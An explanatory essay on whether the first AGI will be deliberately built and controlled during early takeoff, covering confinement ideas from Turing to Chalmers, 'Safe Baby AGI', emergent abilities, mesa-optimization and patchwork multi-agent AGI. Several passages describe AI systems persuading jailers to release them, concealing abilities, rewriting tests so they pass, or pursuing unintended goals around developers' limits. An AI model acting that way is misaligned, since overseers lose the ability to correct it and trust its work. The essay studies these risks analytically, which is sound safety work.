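# Will the first AGI be deliberately built and controlled, and what would that mean for the start of takeoff?

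## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which people it must match, how many tasks it must cover and whether physical work counts, so observers can disagree about whether a system qualifies. Several companies are trying to build one. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

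Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is called fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. People usually expect it to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and each generation speeds up the next. An older name for the result is "intelligence explosion", which the philosopher David Chalmers defines in *The Singularity* as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones.

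The worry about takeoff is that it could happen too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. One reply is that a company or laboratory will build the first AGI deliberately and, while the system is new, will decide what it learns from, which computers it runs on and what it can access. People could then watch the system during the early part of takeoff and stop it if necessary. This reply combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and some of them depend on how developers build these systems.

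### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which for present purposes is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Keep the Future Human, an online essay on AGI, describes training as repeatedly tweaking the weights to improve the network's score on some task, and offers "grown" and "found" as alternatives to "crafted" for describing how the weights are produced. The wording matters because "deliberately built" suggests that someone has a blueprint of the finished network, which nobody does.

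Training starts with pretraining on a huge body of text chosen by the developer. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to word fragments called tokens). The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true word, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 20% and 0.7 for 50%. Over trillions of predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming because these help it predict text, without the developer writing any of those skills into it.

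A network that has only been pretrained continues passages but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers teach it to follow them in post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then have it produce its own and reward some over others. The reward may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates them, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This training makes whatever led to a high reward more likely. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international scientific assessment.

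Before people use the model, the developer normally fixes the weights and wraps the model in software that gives it tools, such as web search, a file system or the ability to run programs, and permissions that limit those tools. The company's own staff often use it first (internal deployment), sometimes long before the public sees it. The weights are a large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes the file for download, the model is called open-weight.

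### Six premises and a conclusion

In this argument, a "project" is an organisation, or a group under one direction, that trains frontier AI systems.

1. The first AGI will come from a project that set out to build it.
2. That project will know, at least roughly, when it has AGI.
3. The project chooses what the system learns from.
4. The project chooses where the system runs and what it can reach.
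5. For a time, nobody else has the system or its equal.
6. Takeoff is slow enough for people to observe the system and correct it.

Therefore the developers shape the early stages of takeoff.

Shaping something means having a large influence on how it goes. Developers could use that influence badly, or use it carefully and still fail, so the conclusion doesn't show that the early stages will go well. Showing that requires the further claim that their influence is enough to get the system to act as intended.

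A project that builds AGI deliberately may still lose control of it. It could set out to build AGI, succeed, know that it has succeeded, and lose the weights to a thief a week later. Someone else would then decide what the system can reach. A project could also choose to give up exclusive possession by releasing the system openly. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek representatives said in early 2025 that they intended to build AGI and release it openly. It also notes that AI models have often been copied, leaked or stolen even when no one planned a release.

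The opposite failure is a well-guarded system with bad training. For example, a model might be kept on sealed, guarded machines, with no copy anywhere else, but its training happened to reward answers that look right over answers that are right. Its developers fully control its environment and have still produced something they did not want. Containment limits the damage and gives people time to look for the fault, but they need other methods to find it.

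A project might also fail only at recognizing AGI. It would have AGI on its own servers, mistake it for another modest improvement on the last model, and give it to staff with the usual broad permissions. The project could have restricted the system all along but saw no reason to.

Intent matters less than its place at the top of the list suggests. If a project produced AGI by accident while training a model to write software, the system would still run on that project's computers, with the data and tools the project had given it. Intent mainly adds preparation. People who expect to produce AGI are more likely to have tests, security and a plan ready, and so are more likely to notice when they have produced it.

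Since the argument needs all or nearly all of its six premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If a reader gave each premise a 90% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are clearly not independent. A project that takes security seriously will probably do better both at limiting what the system can reach and at protecting the weights from theft, which raises the joint probability. Other premises conflict, which lowers it. A slow takeoff allows more time for observation and correction, but makes it less likely that one careful project will do all of that work. If takeoff lasts three years and the leading project is six months ahead, rivals will have their own systems while most of takeoff is still to come.

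### Three kinds of control

"Control" has at least three meanings in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from people accepting that the first AGI will be controlled in one sense and thinking they have accepted it in another.

Control of inputs means deciding what data, tasks and rewards a system is trained on. For example, a developer might remove papers on engineering dangerous viruses from the pretraining text.

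Control of environment means deciding what hardware a system runs on and what networks, tools and people it can reach. For example, a developer might run a new model on machines that have no internet connection and that only a dozen named researchers may use.

Control of behaviour means being able to make the system act as intended. If a developer tells a model to repair a program without altering the tests, and the model does so even when nobody is checking, the developer controls its behaviour in that respect.

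The six premises imply that a project has control of inputs and control of environment, but they don't cover behaviour. Whether good inputs produce good behaviour is an empirical question, discussed in the section on training inputs. In principle, a developer can choose the task, the data and the reward and still get behaviour that nobody chose. For example, if a developer wants working software and rewards code that passes its tests, a model can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

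Environment can partly make up for this, since a misbehaving system is limited in what it can do without a network connection. Developers already take roughly this approach. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of any one does limited harm. This is sensible if you expect each safeguard to fail sometimes. It is also some evidence that developers do not think their choice of training inputs is enough by itself.

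### Early control from Turing to Chalmers

The idea that a machine's makers would raise it like a child is as old as the field. Turing (1950) proposed it for a practical reason. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and he guessed that this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. About sixty workers would have needed fifty years to write that much by hand at his own pace of a thousand digits a day. So he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education, and experience other than education.

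Turing's teaching method resembles one used today. The machine would be built so that a reward makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely. Turing also saw that if the teacher could communicate only through rewards and punishments, the pupil could receive no more information than the number of them applied. The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as a language for giving orders. In today's training, text supplies most of the information that rewards alone would convey far too slowly.

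Turing added a caveat that complicates the optimistic argument. He wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. The teacher therefore controls the inputs but only partly controls the behaviour. Turing's third component, the experience that is not education, also complicates the argument. A developer who pretrains a model on a large part of the public internet has chosen the data but has not read it, and much of it is closer to "other experience" than to a curriculum.

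A year later Turing was also thinking about environment. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him on the possibility of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He does not seem to have had much faith in this over the long run. According to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that same year that machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

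The statistician I. J. Good combined the idea of a child machine with recursive self-improvement. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a baby. People would train it much as they train a baby, by demonstration with positive and negative reinforcement and later by talking. They would then teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen by about 1978. He also thought it desirable that there should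 eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. This is an early version of the claim that it matters who else has the system.

Good's best-known sentence on the subject, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the sentence tend to leave out this condition. The condition is strange because it makes control depend on the machine's cooperation. People already have control of behaviour in the respect that counts if the machine is docile, and its advice about control is worth little if it isn't. Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines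 to design all later ones, on principles he declined to guess. On this view, people themselves direct the making of only the first system, which is why the early stage matters so much.

In 2010 Chalmers sorted the options into internal and external constraints. Internal constraints concern the system's capacities and, above all, its values. He observed that people cannot directly control the final state of a system produced by learning, and can influence it only through the starting state, the learning algorithm and the learning process. One of his proposals, which he did not claim was foolproof, was to give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that the intelligence explosion would go slowly and people could study each generation before allowing the next.

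External constraints concern the relation between the system and people. Chalmers imagined building the first systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, but argued that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe the system to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out. People could also release the system, and a system far more intelligent than they are could work out how to persuade them to do so. He therefore wanted to limit the information that leaks in as well, since a system with access to human texts could model human psychology. Developers who pretrain a system on human texts give up that precaution from the start.

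Even so, Chalmers thought confinement was more promising in the early stages, though hopeless against a superintelligence. He found it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe the systems without giving them control over the world. He also warned that if financial, intellectual or military competition drives the work, the competitors may ignore either kind of constraint.

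### "Safe Baby AGI"

The four-page paper *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) is the fullest statement of the optimistic case. It responds to people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. *Safe Baby AGI* argues that no such guarantee is possible, because an AGI is an adaptive system in an environment that nobody can fully predict, and even someone with the complete source code could not deduce its behaviour in the middle to long term. It concludes that the only way to learn how such systems behave is to build some and study them, and that this can be done responsibly in the laboratory.

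The argument starts from the premise that thinking takes energy, hardware and time, and that intelligent thinking also takes knowledge, which no system can acquire instantly. Any AI is therefore limited and makes mistakes. The first AGI will be more limited than most, because when people switch it on, it has no experience and only the resources and knowledge they have given it.

They then argue that an AGI would have to grow enormously to threaten humanity, and that explosive growth requires more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill, which the system must get from somewhere. For example, learning to read or gaining internet access, whichever came last, would open up vast amounts of knowledge. They conclude that people should prevent such acquisitions in order to prevent a fast takeoff. The methods already available included confinement, virtual worlds, resetting the system and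 monitoring it.

Bieger and colleagues answer the standard objection to confinement, that a superintelligent system would charm its jailers or hide how clever it was, by arguing that a system at the level of a baby can do neither. They add that it should not be hard to detect a system that is radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning harmful skills. They also say that even the most extravagant forecasts do not have an AI going from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in a single step. If there are several steps, there is an opportunity to intervene between them, and developers should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

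The rest of the paper is about the AI's upbringing. Developers have the most influence at the start, when they can teach it peaceful ways of reaching goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. The paper argues that an AI is unlikely to contemplate using skills it doesn't have and was never trained in. It also argues that a limited system probably wouldn't turn on people as readily as some theorists fear, because it would be pursuing many goals at once, might see people as partners, and would know that a failed bid for dominance could get it destroyed.

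The point about resources seems right, and it does not depend on any particular design. But Bieger and colleagues offer no experiment to support their claim that detection should not be difficult, and they could hardly have done so in 2015, when they themselves said that any safety proposal rested on "weak conjecture".

The larger difficulty is the paper's use of the word "baby". In the paper, an AGI can learn almost anything but starts out knowing almost nothing. On the definition used here, an AGI already matches people at most cognitive tasks, and ordinary adults can persuade a guard or conceal an ability. Present methods widen the gap between the two, because a pretrained model has learned to read and has taken in an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a tool or a job. By the time such a model deserved the name AGI, it would no longer be a baby in the paper's sense. The reassurance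 about charm and concealment would instead apply to earlier, weaker models and to stages in the middle of training, when developers may not think they have anything to guard.

A newly trained model would still depend on things that a project can grant or withhold, such as computing power, money, network access and permission to run for long periods. It has none of these by itself, however much it has read, and it would still have to acquire resources more than once to grow. Whether people could act between these acquisitions depends on how far apart they are, which the section on how much time early control buys examines.

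The paper also assumes that a single laboratory has the system to itself. It doesn't discuss rival projects, and it expressly sets aside danger from human misuse, so it leaves out the case in which somebody copies the young system and educates it differently.

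## Could AGI arise without anyone setting out to build it?

The argument's first premise is that the first AGI will come from a project that set out to build it. People who doubt this often talk about "accidental AGI", and they use the phrase for at least four things:

- intelligence that arises in a complex network, such as the internet, with no AI project behind it
- a training run that produces a far more capable model than its developers expected
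- a goal-directed process that forms inside a model during training, without anyone planning it
- general ability that comes from many narrower AI agents and services working together, with no single author

An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools. The four accidents differ a lot in how likely they are and in how much control anyone would have.

### Why most people expect a deliberate AGI

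The leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and other people were trying long before these companies led the field. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better search methods, which identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020.

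The 2020 list looks odd now. It mixes DeepMind and OpenAI with university groups, small companies and individuals' projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two of the four largest projects were brain-research efforts in Lausanne, and a project with about fifty full-time staff counted as large. Anthropic and DeepSeek did not yet exist. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. They did so because including them all would have swamped the survey, and because researchers disagreed about whether deep learning, which all the leading companies now rely on, could lead to AGI.

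The surveys are good evidence that people have been trying to build AGI for a long time, but they don't show that only people who are trying will succeed. A deep-learning group that built AGI without ever mentioning it would not have been on the list. Stated aims are also weak evidence of actual work. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

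The amount of computation needed for training is better evidence. PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a hundred trillion operations per second would need about 800 years to do that, so Google had to run thousands of chips together for weeks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

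Nobody does all this by accident, but the expense shows only that developers mean to build a very capable model. A company could spend the same money hoping for nothing more than a good programming assistant. The expense is also better evidence about the first AGI than about later ones, because better data or methods can reduce the amount of computing an ability requires.

### Intelligence in a network that nobody designed

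Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, a blog post from the mid-2010s, describes how intelligence might arise without an AI project. It suggests that engineers may be unable to build human-like AI step by step, and may instead have to create conditions in which it can appear. The post speculates that the internet might already provide those conditions. At the time, the internet had about 15 billion active connections and a growing number of algorithms that look for structure in data and pass the results to other algorithms, machines and people. The post admits that the idea seems "fairly ludicrous", like hoping for a bicycle from a box of spare parts, and says that nobody knows whether it could happen.

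There is good reason to think the internet won't become an AGI by accident. Training adjusts every part of a neural network to improve the performance of the whole, and nothing comparable acts on the internet. Engineers make a routing algorithm better at routing and a thermostat better at holding a temperature, but no process selects for intelligence in the combined system. The post appeals to evolution, which did produce intelligence without an engineer. But evolution worked over a very long time on large populations of organisms that copied themselves, whereas there is only one internet, and it doesn't reproduce or compete with others.

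Complexity and connections alone give little reason to expect intelligence, and deliberate projects are advancing quickly by a method that works. This kind of accident is therefore probably too unlikely to affect the argument much. But it would be the hardest to control, because nobody would have chosen what the system learned, and switching it off might mean switching off a network on which food and medicine supplies depend.

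### A training run that goes further than expected

Developers can forecast one result of a training run fairly well, namely its loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The usual formula is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where L is the loss, p is the number of weights and d is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from smaller runs. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other two terms shrink as p and d grow. If a were 0.3, for example, doubling the number of weights would cut the middle term by about 19%.

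A developer who knows that the loss will fall from 2.0 to 1.9 still doesn't know whether the new model will be able to repair a program or plan an experiment. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at about 10²³.

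In another of their examples, experts guessed wrong about why a model failed. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the design and suggested that a model that reads text in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but was much larger, later scored above chance.

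Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some of the jumps disappear on smoother measures, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

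Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. They did not consider this conclusive, because jumps also occurred on many tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so no answer can be partly correct. They also could not use the improvement in loss to predict the scale at which the score would jump.

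Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, add that a smooth measure can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, where lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, which is half the error, but both models ignore the question and neither would beat chance. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues conclude that some abilities appear when the pretraining loss falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even with smooth measures.

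On either view, a new ability could still surprise a developer. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer could see an ability coming by tracking a smooth measure, but only if they knew which measure to track and how it translates into success at real work. Much real work is also all or nothing, like the five-digit answer. A program with one bad line, for example, may not run at all. If Du and colleagues are right, a developer can forecast when the loss will reach a given level, but must have seen an ability appear in an earlier model to know which level matters, so the forecast doesn't help with an ability that no model has yet shown.

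More recent work suggests that prediction is sometimes possible but generally unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance jumped abruptly, declined, rose before falling, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend. The paper also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three followed visibly different trends in each. The 39% figure may not apply to frontier developers, who have far larger models and unpublished data. Lourie, Hu and Cho also say that better techniques may overcome the problem.

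Some of the trouble may come from poor tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the formula for loss holds even in models with about 4 million weights, if researchers search hard enough for good training settings. They could not see the trend when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but they could estimate it accurately with 256. This is progress on forecasting loss. To get from loss to ability, they rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities, but that isn't enough to predict what those abilities will be.

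Post-training makes forecasting even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with about the same pretraining compute can perform very differently, because post-training can change performance substantially. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

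So developers will probably keep being surprised by individual abilities. AGI is less likely to surprise them, because it requires so many abilities at once. If forecasting errors on different tasks were independent, some models would beat expectations on a few tasks and fall short on others, but hardly any would beat them on all tasks.

The errors may not be independent, though, because many tasks depend on the same skills. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, a system that is 99% reliable at each step will finish it 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable will finish it 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore improve performance on many long jobs at once. This seems the most plausible way for a single training run to reach AGI much earlier than expected.

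The developer in that case would most likely be a company that was already trying to build AGI and got it early. The exception would be a company that wanted only a better product, but it would still control the inputs and environment.

### A goal that nobody chose

A project could also build AGI on purpose, at about the time it expected to, but still get a system with a goal nobody intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

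Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches among options for one that scores well on some objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The network it produces usually isn't one. When a trained network labels a photograph, for example, it runs a fixed calculation and doesn't compare possible plans. But a network could come to run its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the algorithm that trained it the base optimizer. The network would then have its own objective, and developers would face the problem of inner alignment, which is making that objective match the one they trained it on.

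For example, suppose a developer trains a network to find its way out of mazes, and the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze. The network might learn to plan routes to the exit or to the top right corner. Either would earn a perfect score throughout training. The difference would appear only in a maze with its exit somewhere else, where a network that had learned to reach the corner would still plan its route well but would miss the exit.

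Unintended planning may be less common in narrow systems. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that when developers optimize a system for both quality and efficiency at a limited task, they remove computation that doesn't serve that task. Planning anything except a translation, for example, doesn't help a system translate. This argument is persuasive for translation but less so for AGI, because AGI developers want a system that can plan across many kinds of work. They would be trying to build a planner, and the accident would be that it planned for goals they didn't intend.

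Hubinger and colleagues presented mesa-optimization as something that could happen, and asked under what conditions it would. How often training gives models unintended aims is an empirical question, which the section on training inputs covers. Calling such a system "accidental AGI" is misleading, because someone would still have set out to build it, which is enough for the first premise. But mesa-optimization could make the later premises harder to satisfy, since a capable planner with an unintended goal may have reason to get around its developers' limits.

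### General ability assembled from many parts

The remaining kind of accident challenges the premise more seriously. General ability might first appear in a collection of systems that different people built for different purposes, even though each system is too limited to count as AGI by itself.

Drexler's version is called comprehensive AI services. He thinks of AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a program. One of these services is developing new ones. A collection that can produce whatever new service people need is already general, even if no single system in it is. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his term is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Recursive self-improvement could happen here too, without any system needing to rewrite itself. It would take place across a whole research and development process, as AI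 tools took over more of the work of making AI tools.

In this picture, many people share control. Research on basic techniques could go quickly with little human guidance, but developing an application requires a lot, because developers have to find out what users want. Independent systems could also check one another's work. Drexler thinks such services would leave little practical reason to build a single self-improving AGI.

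He doesn't claim that this removes the danger. Services working closely together might begin to behave like an agent in ways nobody intended, and he calls for more study of when this would happen. He also thinks that advanced services would make a unified AGI easier to build, and that somebody probably will build one unless prevented, because so many people want it. On his account, general ability may therefore arrive without any single developer building it, and a deliberately built AGI may follow.

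Since 2019 developers have moved away from the more specialized systems Drexler described, and one pretrained model now translates, writes programs and answers questions. But companies also give these models tools and split jobs among several of them, which is closer to what he described.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop the idea for networks of such agents. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills that can together do what none can do alone. In their small-scale example, agents produce a financial report. One agent divides up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first then combines the results.

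Their case for expecting this on a large scale is mostly economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper, more specialized agents when those are good enough. Agents with different strengths then have a reason to pass work to each other, and shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make this easier. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

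Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between such systems being assembled on purpose and forming spontaneously. Developers can include safeguards from the start in a system they assemble on purpose. A spontaneous one might build up gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that splits up jobs and assigns the pieces. People might not immediately recognize that it had formed. Some of the parts could be human, with agents setting the objectives and hiring people for narrow or physical tasks.

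One reason spontaneous AGI is less likely to come first is that individual models are improving quickly. Tomašev and colleagues supported their case partly by pointing out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that the length of task Claude Mythos Preview could complete half the time had reached at least 16 hours. As single models become able to do more, achieving general capability depends less on a network of separate models.

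The leading companies can also combine agents themselves. They have the best models, can try many ways of organizing them, and would profit from the result. If a company assembles a hundred of its own agents into something that qualifies as AGI, it has still built AGI deliberately. The premise fails only if the agents belong to different parties and nobody meant to create the whole. That is possible, but the open network would have to reach AGI before the companies that supply many of its best parts.

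If it did happen, people would have to control the whole through its parts. Each agent would have an owner who could stop it. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one underlying model. In that case, the company hosting the model could halt many of them at once by refusing to run them. But it couldn't stop copies of open-weight models running on other people's machines. It would also have to realize that something was wrong and be willing to cut off customers whose own agents had done nothing unusual.

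Tomašev and colleagues accept that central oversight may not be possible, and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable when many parties contribute to an outcome. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly argues that verifying each agent separately does not assure the safety of the system they form together. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity in response to warning signs, such as a group of agents accumulating computing power, and trained human overseers would have authority to intervene. They suggest that this system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the internal workings of one mind.

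That may be true inside such a market, but somebody would have to run it and persuade people to use it, and Tomašev and colleagues see difficulties with both. The market is valuable because agents in it can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so also gives them a possible way to escape. Careful agents may also cost more and run more slowly than careless ones, so businesses would have a reason to choose careless ones unless safety certification earned a higher price. The market is still only a proposal, and if a patchwork AGI formed without it, many parties would each control part of the system but nobody would control all of it.

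### Unplanned and unforeseen

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) offers a way to classify these cases, although he was studying how an AI becomes dangerous, not whether anyone meant to build it. He divides the pathways by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system itself), which gives eight categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

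In Yampolskiy's scheme, "on purpose" means that someone intentionally made the AI dangerous, so a deliberately built AI is not necessarily safe. He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous type. In most of his other categories, somebody also built the system intentionally, but something then went wrong. The clearest exceptions are in the category for causes in the AI's surroundings before deployment, where people obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space. He thought any advanced AI would most likely be "directly designed or evolved".

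| Accident | Nearest of Yampolskiy's categories | Does it deny that AGI is deliberate? | Who could still control the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence arising in a network | Surroundings, before deployment | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| A training run that goes further than expected | Mistake, before deployment, if harm follows | Usually not; it denies that the result is foreseen | The developer |
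| An unplanned goal inside a model | Mistake, before deployment | No; it denies that the goal is foreseen | The developer, if the system does not get around its limits |
| General ability from many agents | The system itself, after deployment | Yes, if nobody meant to assemble the whole | Owners and model hosts, each in part |

Some of these cases fit Yampolskiy's categories only loosely. He uses the "system itself" category mainly for AI that modifies itself, but he also includes individually safe AIs that could become dangerous as a group. The term "before deployment" also has little meaning for an intelligence that nobody deployed.

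People often confuse doubt that anyone will set out to build AGI with doubt that developers will know what they are getting. An unexpectedly capable model and an unplanned goal are both quite plausible, but they are reasons for the second doubt, since a project would normally have set out to build the system in either case. Of the scenarios in the table, only the spontaneous network and the unplanned collection of agents would leave AGI without a builder. The network is very unlikely. The collection of agents is worth taking seriously and accounts for most of the remaining doubt about the first premise, but a company that is trying to build AGI will probably get there first.

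## Would the developers know that they had built it?

The argument's second premise is that a project will know, at least roughly, when it has AGI. The precautions people propose for AGI include running a new model on isolated machines, letting only a few researchers use it, and testing it for weeks before giving it any work. A company that does all this will fall behind one that doesn't, so few companies would do it for every model they train. A company that plans to reserve these precautions for AGI therefore has to recognize when it has built AGI.

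A company could build AGI without knowing it, either because people disagree about what counts as AGI or because the company doesn't know what its system can do. The second problem gets less attention but is probably more dangerous, because a company that knew exactly what its system could do would have most of what it needs to choose precautions, whatever it called the system.

### One system under three definitions

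OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale of five levels from "emerging" to "superhuman". Metaculus, a forecasting website, lists specific tests in its question about the first general AI system so that forecasts can be settled. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, does well by some of these standards but not others.

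| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's "emerging" level | Performing about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Performing at least as well as half of skilled adults across such tasks | Disputed |
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not shown |
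| Metaculus's question | One system that passes for a person in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out, averages 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and can assemble a model car if given a suitable robot | Not shown; the car is the clearest gap |

DeepMind's researchers put ChatGPT on the emerging level in 2023, so Astra easily reaches that level. The next level, competent AGI, is harder to judge. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester, using their own criteria, call Astra an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They admit that it learns only within a session and is still an unreliable collaborator. The AGI Society considered the published evidence insufficient, partly because it could find no comparable tests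 of some abilities.

Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence does not show that Astra meets the charter's standard of being superior to humans at most economically valuable work. The launch demonstrations included tasks that people already do on computers, such as laying out circuit boards and building web applications, but much valuable work is nothing like these tasks.

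Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition includes physical work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 60% of paid work (by value) on computers, and that a system beats them at 80% of that work and at no other work. If computer work stands in for cognitive tasks, the system is an AGI on the definition used here. But it beats people at only 48% of all paid work, which falls short of the "most" required by OpenAI's charter. A developer that promised special care for AGI could therefore delay that care for a long time by choosing a demanding definition, even while reporting its test results accurately.

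### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He did not formally declare AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was doing so, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). It had done so under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He also told an interviewer that the moment of general agreement OpenAI once imagined had not come, according to Diario TI.

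One of the people best placed to recognize AGI expects the date to become clear in hindsight. He may well be right, but that would be too late for precautions that are supposed to begin on the day.

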